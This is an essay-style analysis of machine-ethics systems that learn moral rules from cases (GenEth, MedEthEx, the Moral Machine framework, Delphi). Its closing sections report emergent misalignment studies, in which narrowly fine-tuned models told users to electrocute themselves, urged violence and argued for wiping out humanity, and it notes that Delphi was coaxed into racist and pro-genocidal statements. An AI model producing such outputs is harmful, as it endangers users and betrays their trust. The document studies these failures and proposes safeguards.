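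Susan Anderson has long held that only humans should make life-and-death decisions. In the same interview, she says driverless cars are consistent with this because their decisions "were determined by humans who gave them rules to follow", and humans will be accountable for the results. Her argument treats the car's choices as people's choices. This is plausible for rules that a majority has considered and approved, the kind she has in mind, but less plausible for a learned rule. People supplied everything that went into GenEth's four-case principle, but nobody decided that the car should let the driver hit the pedestrian. If such a car went on sale, its makers would be accountable for failing to test the rule, which is different from having chosen what the car did.

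### Does learning from cases count as top-down?

In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) classifies the Andersons' method as top-down because they adopt principles from Beauchamp and Childress, which they take to capture the experts' intuitions. She also grants that their system derives abstract rules from samples and shows a certain amount of moral learning, so the classification may not mean that they gave the machine its principles ready-made.

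Such a system seems to fit her own definition of a hybrid as one that starts with a predefined framework of moral values and adapts it to specific contexts by learning. MedEthEx started with three duties and learned from cases how to balance them.

Misselhorn could reply that the learning has to adapt the machine to the person it serves, whereas the Andersons' systems finish learning before they serve anyone. Read this way, "top-down" describes the finished machine. EthEl is a clear example because it received MedEthEx's complete rule, so its principle was fixed before it reminded its first patient. But the label doesn't describe how people arrived at the rule. It fits GenEth least, because even GenEth's duties came from the ethicist's cases, and a sixth case reversed its answer about the pedestrian.

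Misselhorn's complaint that learned rules are rigid is fair for a robot that looks after one person for years. But rigid rules are also easier to predict, and she rejects purely bottom-up machines partly because they are hard to predict. A care home's staff can read a finished rule before they switch the robot on, but not what a robot will later learn from its user.

### Should ethicists' intuitions supply the answers?

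A principle can be new and still rest on bad verdicts. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) build on the Andersons' work but object that it depends on ethicists' intuitions. They point out that an intuition is not an argument. Experiments have found that irrelevant features of a situation affect people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim claim that professionals do no better.

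Hooker and Kim's evidence for the claim about professionals was thin. They say in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their ethical beliefs and doesn't study their intuitions directly. Because people often act on intuition, Hooker and Kim infer from the behaviour that the intuitions are unreliable. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) makes a stronger case and cites several studies of philosophers' own judgements. In one, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read a set of dilemmas affected their answers.

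If order affects ethicists too, it could affect what GenEth learns, since an ethicist enters her cases one after another. Having several ethicists see the cases in different orders would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't correct a bias they all shared. The Andersons can reply that they rely on cases with clear answers, and that an irrelevant detail is less likely to change someone's mind about the pedestrian case than about a close case. This reply defends each verdict but not the choice of cases, because nobody votes on which cases to include.

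Hooker and Kim also think it is inconsistent to build driverless cars partly because human error causes accidents, and then train them on human intuition. But drivers make mistakes because they are tired, distracted or drunk. An ethicist who has a week to think about six cases is in a better position, even if she is fallible.

Hooker and Kim's point about disagreement is harder to answer. The Andersons would keep machines out of situations where ethicists disagree, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may end up in one anyway, where doing nothing is also a choice. A manufacturer can decide not to build a robot that advises on abortion, but it can't keep a car away from every disputed situation on the road. The Andersons also argue that disagreement doesn't show there is no right answer, citing the consensus that eventually formed against slavery, and that describing a dispute by features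 and degrees may help to resolve it. Both may be true in the long run, but neither helps a car that has to act before the dispute is resolved.

Hooker and Kim also object that a person's autonomy would have to count for more when more people want to violate it. Suppose a company could raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager, who would then go to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough.

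This is a good objection to adding up weights, which the Andersons' rules don't do. A clause can require a certain autonomy differential and set no limit on the benefit lost, as MedEthEx's first clause does for fully autonomous refusals. With such a clause, the manager would be safe however many shareholders there were, but somebody would still have to enter a case from which the program could learn it.

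### Deriving principles from reasons

Hooker and Kim's alternative is deontological, meaning it judges actions by rules of duty, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. They start from the idea that an action, unlike a reflex, is something a person does for reasons. An action can therefore be written as an action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this." Reasons don't depend on who has them, so if they justify an action for one person, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply.

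From this they derive a generalization principle. In Kim and colleagues' notation, an agent *a* with reasons *C* for an action *A* must satisfy

◇ₐ*P*(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*))

The symbol ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe what follows, *P* means that it is physically possible, and ⇒ₓ means that person *x* takes the reasons to justify the action. The agent *a* must therefore be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a* still had the same reasons and acted on them. For example, an ambulance driver might plan to use his siren whenever it would get him to his destination sooner, emergency or not. This plan fails because if every ambulance driver did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens, and he would no longer have his reason for using one.

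Under the second principle, an agent must not interfere with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent. Under the third, the agent must choose, among the actions that pass the first two tests, one that it can rationally believe will do the most good. The agent here is the programmer, since Hooker and Kim don't think current machines are autonomous enough to have obligations.

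Hooker and Kim apply this to one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient refuses medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable and the ethicists say that the machine shouldn't notify anyone. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying would violate his autonomy. He may prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not a plan, and notifying doesn't stop him from doing anything. They looked for an opposing argument in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only opinion. They also assume that notifying does more good, so their principles favour it. If notifying also made the patient lose some privileges, the institution would need his informed consent to the policy, and he would need a realistic alternative to consenting.

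This improves on the ethicists' answer only if plans are all that matter. A patient may reasonably resent a machine that reports every comfort he turns down, even if it never interferes with his plans. Hooker and Kim can say that this resentment isn't about autonomy as they define it. But many people would reject the definition because of this case, and so would be using an intuition to test a principle.

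The definition is more plausible in the driving cases. Kim and colleagues describe someone who is crossing the street to catch a bus and hasn't noticed a car. Pulling him back doesn't violate his autonomy, because he planned to cross only if no cars were coming. Similarly, the driver in Case 6 presumably plans to drive on only if nobody is in front of him, so taking over doesn't interfere with his plan. If he meant to hit the person, his plan would be unethical, and overriding it wouldn't violate his autonomy. Either way, the −2 for autonomy in Case 6 should be 0. The drifting driver in Case 2 probably doesn't plan to drift, so his score should change too. Hooker and Kim's approach would keep both verdicts but correct the scores, which would remove much of the conflict that GenEth had to resolve.

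However, someone has to identify the plans, and a verdict can depend on how they describe them. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If that is how his reason is described, he could pass the generalization test, since such meetings are rare. If his reason is described as the importance of being on time, he fails. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true of his reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children, the boss isn't part of his reason. This requirement is sensible, but applying it takes judgement about a person's reasons, much as GenEth's ethicist needs judgement to decide which features of a case matter.

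### Learning facts instead of principles

Kim and colleagues' proposal separates ethics from learning more strictly than any system described so far. Designers would take the principles from moral philosophy. Each principle would yield a proposition to test for a given action plan, such as "sirens would still work if every ambulance used them on every trip." The machine would learn only whether the proposition is true, perhaps from surveys of drivers.

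People's expectations can still affect which action is right. In some countries, drivers pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. In other countries, the same manoeuvre causes crashes. A car that learned local expectations would pull out in the first case and wait in the second, while following the same principle of doing the most good. The designers would have fixed that principle deliberately, but they might not foresee what the car would do in a city they had never visited.

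Kim and colleagues defend this division mainly on the ground that purely factual premises can't validly imply a moral conclusion. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. That people say such things doesn't make it right to say them. The argument is strong against copying behaviour but weaker against GenEth, whose inputs are already moral judgements, such as "the car should take over here", rather than reports of what cars or drivers usually do. It applies to GenEth only if the input is really "an ethicist said that the car should take over". The Andersons then need the further premise that ethicists are usually right about such cases.

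Kim and colleagues also call it viciously circular to get principles from training data, because people need principles to judge whether the data are any good. A defender of reflective equilibrium would answer that judgements and principles can correct each other, as long as people are willing to revise both. Independent principles need support too, and Kim and colleagues say they don't defend theirs, referring readers to other work. If that work tests the principles against examples, they also depend partly on cases.

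Kim and colleagues' driving example shows how much can depend on a supposed matter of fact. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking might cause a crash but might not, so the driver can rationally believe that braking is compatible with the other driver's plans. Kim and colleagues say this holds even if a safe stop is improbable. But they say the driver can't rationally believe that failing to brake is compatible with the pedestrian's plans. They conclude that he should brake, and they see no need to compare the expected harm.

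That is probably the right answer for one pedestrian and one driver behind. But there is also a slim chance that the pedestrian will jump clear. If a slim chance is enough in one comparison and not in the other, the result depends on where someone sets the threshold for rational belief. The argument would also be the same if the vehicle behind were a full coach. GenEth has a related weakness. An ethicist with only one score for preventing harm to people would have to weigh the pedestrian against the passengers before entering the case into the program.

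The two approaches could check each other. Kim and colleagues suggest that people might extract rules from a learning system and evaluate them by independent principles, and GenEth's clauses are already written as rules. GenEth's four-case principle allowed an inattentive driver to stay in control with a person in front of the car. This is incompatible with whatever that person planned to do next, so the principle would have failed the autonomy test before anyone entered Case 6, provided the tester noticed that a harm differential of −3 could include running someone over.

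## The risks of learning from chosen examples

Adding Case 6 stopped GenEth's driving principle from letting an inattentive driver run somebody over. The finished principle still has gaps, because the program had no evidence about conflicts missing from its six cases.

### Conflicts missing from the cases

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car, which can avoid her only by swerving out of its lane. Swerving scores 2 lower than staying in lane on lane-keeping and 2 higher on preventing harm, and the two actions are otherwise equal. Under the principle's third clause, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm, so swerving is preferable. The first clause applies the same threshold to lane-keeping, so staying is also preferable, and the two actions tie. They would still tie if swerving scored 4 higher on preventing harm, the largest difference on the scale.

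This calculation and the ones that follow apply the published clauses to situations that Anderson and Anderson did not consider. They ruled this conflict out when they wrote the cases. In Cases 4 and 6, something is in front of the car, but the driver can't change lanes. In Case 1 he can change lanes, but both actions score the same for lane-keeping. Removing complications makes a case easier to judge, but here it also removed the conflict that the car would have to resolve.

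Five duties can conflict in ten pairs. For each pair, the table gives the result when one action is better by 2 on the first duty, the other is better by 2 on the second, and they are equal on the other three.

| Duties in conflict | Cases with this conflict | Result under the final principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lane and autonomy | 2 | Lane wins |
| Speed limit and autonomy | 3, 5 | Speed limit wins |
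| Harm and autonomy | 4, 6 | Harm wins |
| Harm and speed limit | 3 | Harm wins |
| Collision and autonomy | 4 | Tie |
| Lane and harm | None | Tie |
| Lane and collision | None | Tie |
| Lane and speed limit | None | Tie |
| Collision and harm | None | Tie |
| Collision and speed limit | None | Tie |

The principle produces a tie for every conflict that the cases don't include. It also produces a tie between preventing a collision and respecting autonomy, because the only case with that conflict also involved serious harm to people.

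The five differentials can combine in 18,225 ways, and the two actions tie in 12,995 of them, or 71%. Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, so the 71% doesn't measure how often the principle would leave real dilemmas undecided. The count still shows that a principle can be complete and consistent on its training cases and leave most other cases undecided.

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) say in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* that such a tie provides no ethical justification for choosing one action over the other. For close ties, Michael Anderson advises choosing either action when time runs out, which would leave the pedestrian's life to chance.

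Anderson and Anderson answer the general problem by saying that more cases are likely to refine the principle, and that GenEth's help system suggests which kinds to add. One more case would fix this conflict. If the ethicist entered the swerve as the right action, the program would have to narrow the first clause, for example by also requiring a harm differential of at least −1, and the car would then swerve.

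The help system might not lead her to that case, though. In the Andersons' 2013 description, one of its suggestions is to add cases about duties not yet in the principle, but lane-keeping and harm are both in it already. Having the program check all 18,225 combinations and show her the ties would be more reliable. She could easily work through ten pairs of duties, but the value-driven care robot has seven duties and therefore 21 pairs, plus conflicts among three or more.

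### Cases on which ethicists agree

The Andersons train their systems on cases whose answers ethicists agree about. This makes the verdicts more trustworthy but less informative. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant would both stop the car in Case 6, so the case can't help a program choose between their theories. The Andersons leave out the cases where the two would disagree. Rules that fit every agreed case could therefore give different answers to a disputed one, and the program's answer would depend on how it generalizes. The Ethical Turing Test is unlikely to reveal this, since most of its questions were training cases.

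The Andersons would not let machines decide disputed cases. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), to which they contributed, they recommend keeping people involved.

To follow this advice, a machine would have to recognize when a decision is disputed. The driving principle doesn't identify such decisions. It ranks at least one action above the other in all 18,225 combinations, so it always gives an answer. A designer could have the machine call a person whenever two actions tie, though this would work better in a care home than in a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. But the ties come from conflicts that the cases left out, which need not be controversial. For example, few ethicists would object to swerving for a pedestrian if the next lane is clear. Yet the principle gives a firm answer about the mild speeder, whom some ethicists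 might leave alone.

Anderson and Anderson suggest that each clause might have a degree of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority that agreed on its training cases. A care robot could then act on a clause that all the ethicists supported, and call a nurse when the relevant clause had only a narrow majority. The robot would then have some information about disagreement, but only if the designers included some disputed cases in the training.

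### Learning from the public's verdicts

Awad and colleagues, who include both Andersons, propose using the public's preferences to settle disputes that experts can't. Their framework has five steps:

1. Experts choose the features that conflict, such as the number of lives at stake and whether people are obeying the law.
2. Researchers write short scenarios, or vignettes, that combine these features in different ways.
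3. Members of the public say which action they prefer in each vignette.
4. An ILP program learns a principle from the majority verdicts.
5. The researchers state the principle as a rule for machines and as a policy that people can read.

They tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare. In each dilemma, the car must hit either one person or two people of the opposite sex. One side is crossing the road legally and the other illegally. The people are all adults in half of the dilemmas and all children in the other half. About 1,200 visitors had given about 15,500 answers to these dilemmas.

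In all 16, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally. A rule about legality alone would therefore be complete and consistent. The ILP program learned something more complicated. Under its rule, an action is preferable if it satisfies either of these clauses:

- The differential for sparing females is at least −3, for sparing law-abiding people at least −2, and for sparing the young at least −1.
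- The differential for sparing males is at least +2, for sparing law-abiding people at least −2, and for sparing the young at least −1.

The learned rule's conditions on sex and age weren't needed to match any majority verdict, but they can change what the car does. Suppose it has to hit either a man who is crossing legally or a girl who isn't. A policy of sparing the law-abiding would spare the man. The learned rule spares the girl if the two actions are scored as in the article's example of a child and several adults. Sparing the man is worse by 2 on sparing the young, which neither clause of the rule allows, while sparing the girl is worse by 2 on legality, which the first clause allows. Many people would approve of sparing the girl, but none of the 16 dilemmas had a child on one side and an adult on the other. Awad and colleagues also quote a German commission's guideline for automated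 vehicles that strictly prohibits distinctions by age or gender, and the learned rule makes both.

Awad and colleagues recognize that their rule doesn't state the public's policy very clearly, so they use a second algorithm, Find-S, to find a clearer statement. Find-S starts with the strictest possible rule and loosens it just enough to cover each positive case. They interpret the result as favouring the law-abiding, but the printed rule accepts an action that is worse by 3 for legality.

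This seems to be a mistake. The worked example of Find-S uses the verdicts of an invented policy from an earlier test of the method, and the public gave the opposite verdicts in four of the dilemmas about children. The printed rule doesn't fit the invented verdicts either, because it also covers the negative version of the first case. With the public's verdicts, Find-S would require a legality differential of at least +3, which does express the policy of sparing the law-abiding. An advantage of readable rules is that anyone can find this mistake by hand, but only if they check the rule against the cases.

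Most of the website's users were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, so Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample. They also warn that the public can be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority can put its own interests above a minority's. The experts still choose the features, and Awad and colleagues call that choice debatable and often biased.

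The framework gives the designers an answer to a disputed case, but the program learns nothing about the dispute. It gives a verdict that 51% of people supported the same weight as one that 99% supported.

### The moral frame problem

A machine may also fail to notice that a situation raises an ethical question. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos call this the moral frame problem. The original frame problem in artificial intelligence is how a machine can work out which facts matter to its task without checking everything it knows. Gounaris and Kosteletos ask how a finite set of principles could be enough for a machine to recognize every situation in which ethics matters.

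Susan Anderson replies that, for the foreseeable future, such machines will probably work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features. She also relies on her view that a machine should apply its principle to everything it does.

Susan Anderson's second reply removes the need to decide whether a situation is an ethical one, but the machine still has to detect what is at stake. Suppose a resident tells the value-driven robot that her nephew has been taking money from her purse. None of the robot's ten perceptions records this, so it gives its six actions the same scores as if she had said nothing, and it may go off to look for a task. It has applied its principle to the situation, as Anderson recommends, but has missed the ethical problem the resident raised.

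Her first reply is stronger for some machines than for others. The features that matter for a device that only reminds people about medication may fit on a short list. But a robot that moves around a care home all day will come across a much wider range of situations, including bullying, grief, theft and people who have locked themselves out.

Anderson and Anderson keep some of these difficulties out of the principle. They say time and probability affect a feature's value but aren't features themselves, and they leave both to other parts of the system. This keeps the principle short, but the frame problem then reappears in whatever part of the system assigns those values.

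Michael Anderson points out that people have the same problem, since any agent with finite abilities will make mistakes and, he hopes, learn from them. This is true, but a carer who hears about the nephew can see that the theft matters even if nobody trained her on a case of theft. For the robot to recognize this, an ethicist would have to add a feature and an engineer would have to find a way to detect it. Until then, every robot of the same model would miss the theft.

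### Delphi: 1.7 million judgements

A language model can take in almost any situation that a person can describe, so its designers don't need to list the relevant features first. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi to predict how people would judge everyday situations. Their training set contained 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from paid online workers who were educated white Americans. The team turned these judgements, which came from four existing collections, into questions and answers. They then used them to train an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions.

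Delphi matched people's judgements in 92.8% of held-out cases. GPT-4, a long-superseded model with no special training for the task, matched them in 79.5%. When trained on only 0.1% of its examples, or about 1,700, Delphi still reached 86.9%, which suggests that much of its ability came from what the model had learned before this training. Delphi can also respond to details that change a judgement. For example, it classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

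When the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, visitors quickly found that they could easily get it to make racist, sexist or pro-genocidal pronouncements, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi also labelled spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children as fine, but spending 15 billion as wasteful. Within days, the institute added a disclaimer, and then terms that visitors had to accept before asking a question.

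Jiang and colleagues later measured one kind of bias in Delphi by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output denied the right in 1.3% of the 8,094 combinations. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation.

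When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than judged what they deserve. But a robot that used Delphi to decide whose property to respect would need to get both right.

Delphi was highly accurate on held-out cases despite these problems because those cases came from the same collections as the training cases. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to an early version of the project, questions whether the collections are a good sample of the situations that call for moral judgement, and how anyone could tell. It also criticises them for mixing moral judgements with medical and religious ones. For instance, Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy is sensible advice but hardly a moral judgement.

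Jiang and colleagues include conventions deliberately, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. Olson and Forbus built their program on the opposite view. If Olson and Forbus are right, a system trained like Delphi cannot distinguish which of the norms it learned should still apply when local custom changes. Delphi's answers do reflect some cultural differences. It labels a greeting kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labels eating with the left hand normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

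The people who supplied the judgements were fairly alike. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that in one of the collections, on social bias, 82% identified as white and the average age was 36. Adding another million judgements from similar people would do little to correct prejudices they share.

### Adding principles to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues started from examples because they thought language models were bad at applying abstract rules to messy situations, and because they wanted to keep their own values out of the system as far as possible. They found a precedent in Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements about particular cases. His later method of reflective equilibrium also gave principles a role. Following him, Jiang and colleagues now argue that a moral machine needs both examples to capture the details of situations and top-down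 constraints to counter widespread prejudice.

The Delphi researchers tried two ways of combining top-down and bottom-up methods. First, they collected questions that Delphi had answered badly in the public demonstration, many about social justice, and paid people to judge them. Training on these extra cases reduced the error rate in the human-rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The judgements still came from ordinary people, so this method is top-down only in that the researchers chose the cases to fill particular gaps. Visitors to the website had exposed those gaps with their questions, much as Case 6 exposed a gap in GenEth.

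The second design is a full hybrid of Delphi and fixed rules. The program breaks an event, such as committing genocide for the greater good, into parts and rephrases it. Delphi judges each version, and ten rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, including one against killing, supply further judgements. The program then looks for the set of judgements that violates the fewest logical constraints. In this example, Delphi's approval of achieving a greater good conflicts with its own judgement about genocide and with the rule against killing, so the program can discard that approval.

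This design exposes some of Delphi's reasoning by showing which judgements the program discarded. The fixed rules count as evidence alongside Delphi's own judgements, which can outweigh them, whereas no amount of testimony could outweigh one of Olson and Forbus's axioms.

### What examples teach beyond their content

Delphi learned prejudices from its examples. Language models can also learn behavior that appears in none of their examples. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) only on computer code with security holes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers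 call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in the experiment, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misbehaviour. The code was identical, so the model must have learned something from the apparent purpose of writing it.

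Later experiments produced the effect with other kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The persona paper suggests that the bad examples strengthen a character, or persona, that the model had already learned to imitate. It identifies a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to this kind of character and exist before any fine-tuning. Suppressing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

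Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also find that the earlier training matters. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. The explanation is still disputed. Domingues and colleagues list rival accounts based on the intentions the data imply and on the training process, and note that researchers have supported each with different models and data.

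They also doubt that the published rates are comparable. Most studies use a language model to grade the answers, often using fewer than about fifty questions, and the result changes with the questions, the grader and the pass mark. A model may also give a harmful answer because fine-tuning has made it less competent. So a rate of 40.7% in one study and 27.7% in another doesn't mean the first model was worse.

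Domingues and colleagues tried to fix this with a larger benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the bad answers caused it rather than fine-tuning itself. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed.

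The controls are reassuring for anyone who trains a model on cases that ethicists have judged carefully, but good answers may not protect the model completely. Domingues and colleagues also cite studies that produced the effect with examples that looked harmless individually, such as statements of aesthetic preference. An ethicist reviewing such examples one at a time would have no reason to object to any of them.

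### Does this apply to programs that learn rules?

Emergent misalignment is not a plausible risk for MedEthEx or GenEth. Neither program has any earlier training, so a few bad cases have no hidden character to strengthen. A wrong verdict in a case such as Case 3 can still lead to wrong verdicts in other cases, but the error is limited to the five driving duties, and someone could find it by reading the clauses. Similarly, misleading teachers had to corrupt Olson and Forbus's program one norm at a time.

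The risk applies to robots that use language models. If a maker fine-tunes a household robot's model on a narrow set of cases, the model may start to interpret the robot's written constitution differently, even if nobody has changed the text since the last inspection. Rereading the constitution wouldn't reveal this, so the maker would have to repeat the safety tests after each round of training, including tests on subjects that the new cases didn't cover.

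The security-course control suggests a further precaution, which is to include the reason for the robot's action in each training case. Suppose a company trains a care robot on cases in which the robot rightly overrides a patient's refusal. If the cases record only the refusal and the override, the robot might learn that patients' wishes don't matter much. Adding the reason, for example that the patient was confused and had already taken a double dose, might prevent this. The control involved computer code, so the company would need to test whether the precaution also works with care robots.

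Designs that combine the two methods need particular attention because fine-tuning the language model can change the robot's behavior without changing its principle. An engineer could solve part of the moral frame problem by having a language model read each situation and score the possible actions, then applying a principle learned with GenEth to those scores. The robot might then notice the stolen money. But if later fine-tuning led the model to score ignoring a resident's complaint as 0 for harm instead of −2, the robot would start to ignore such complaints, and an ethicist who checked the principle would not see the change.
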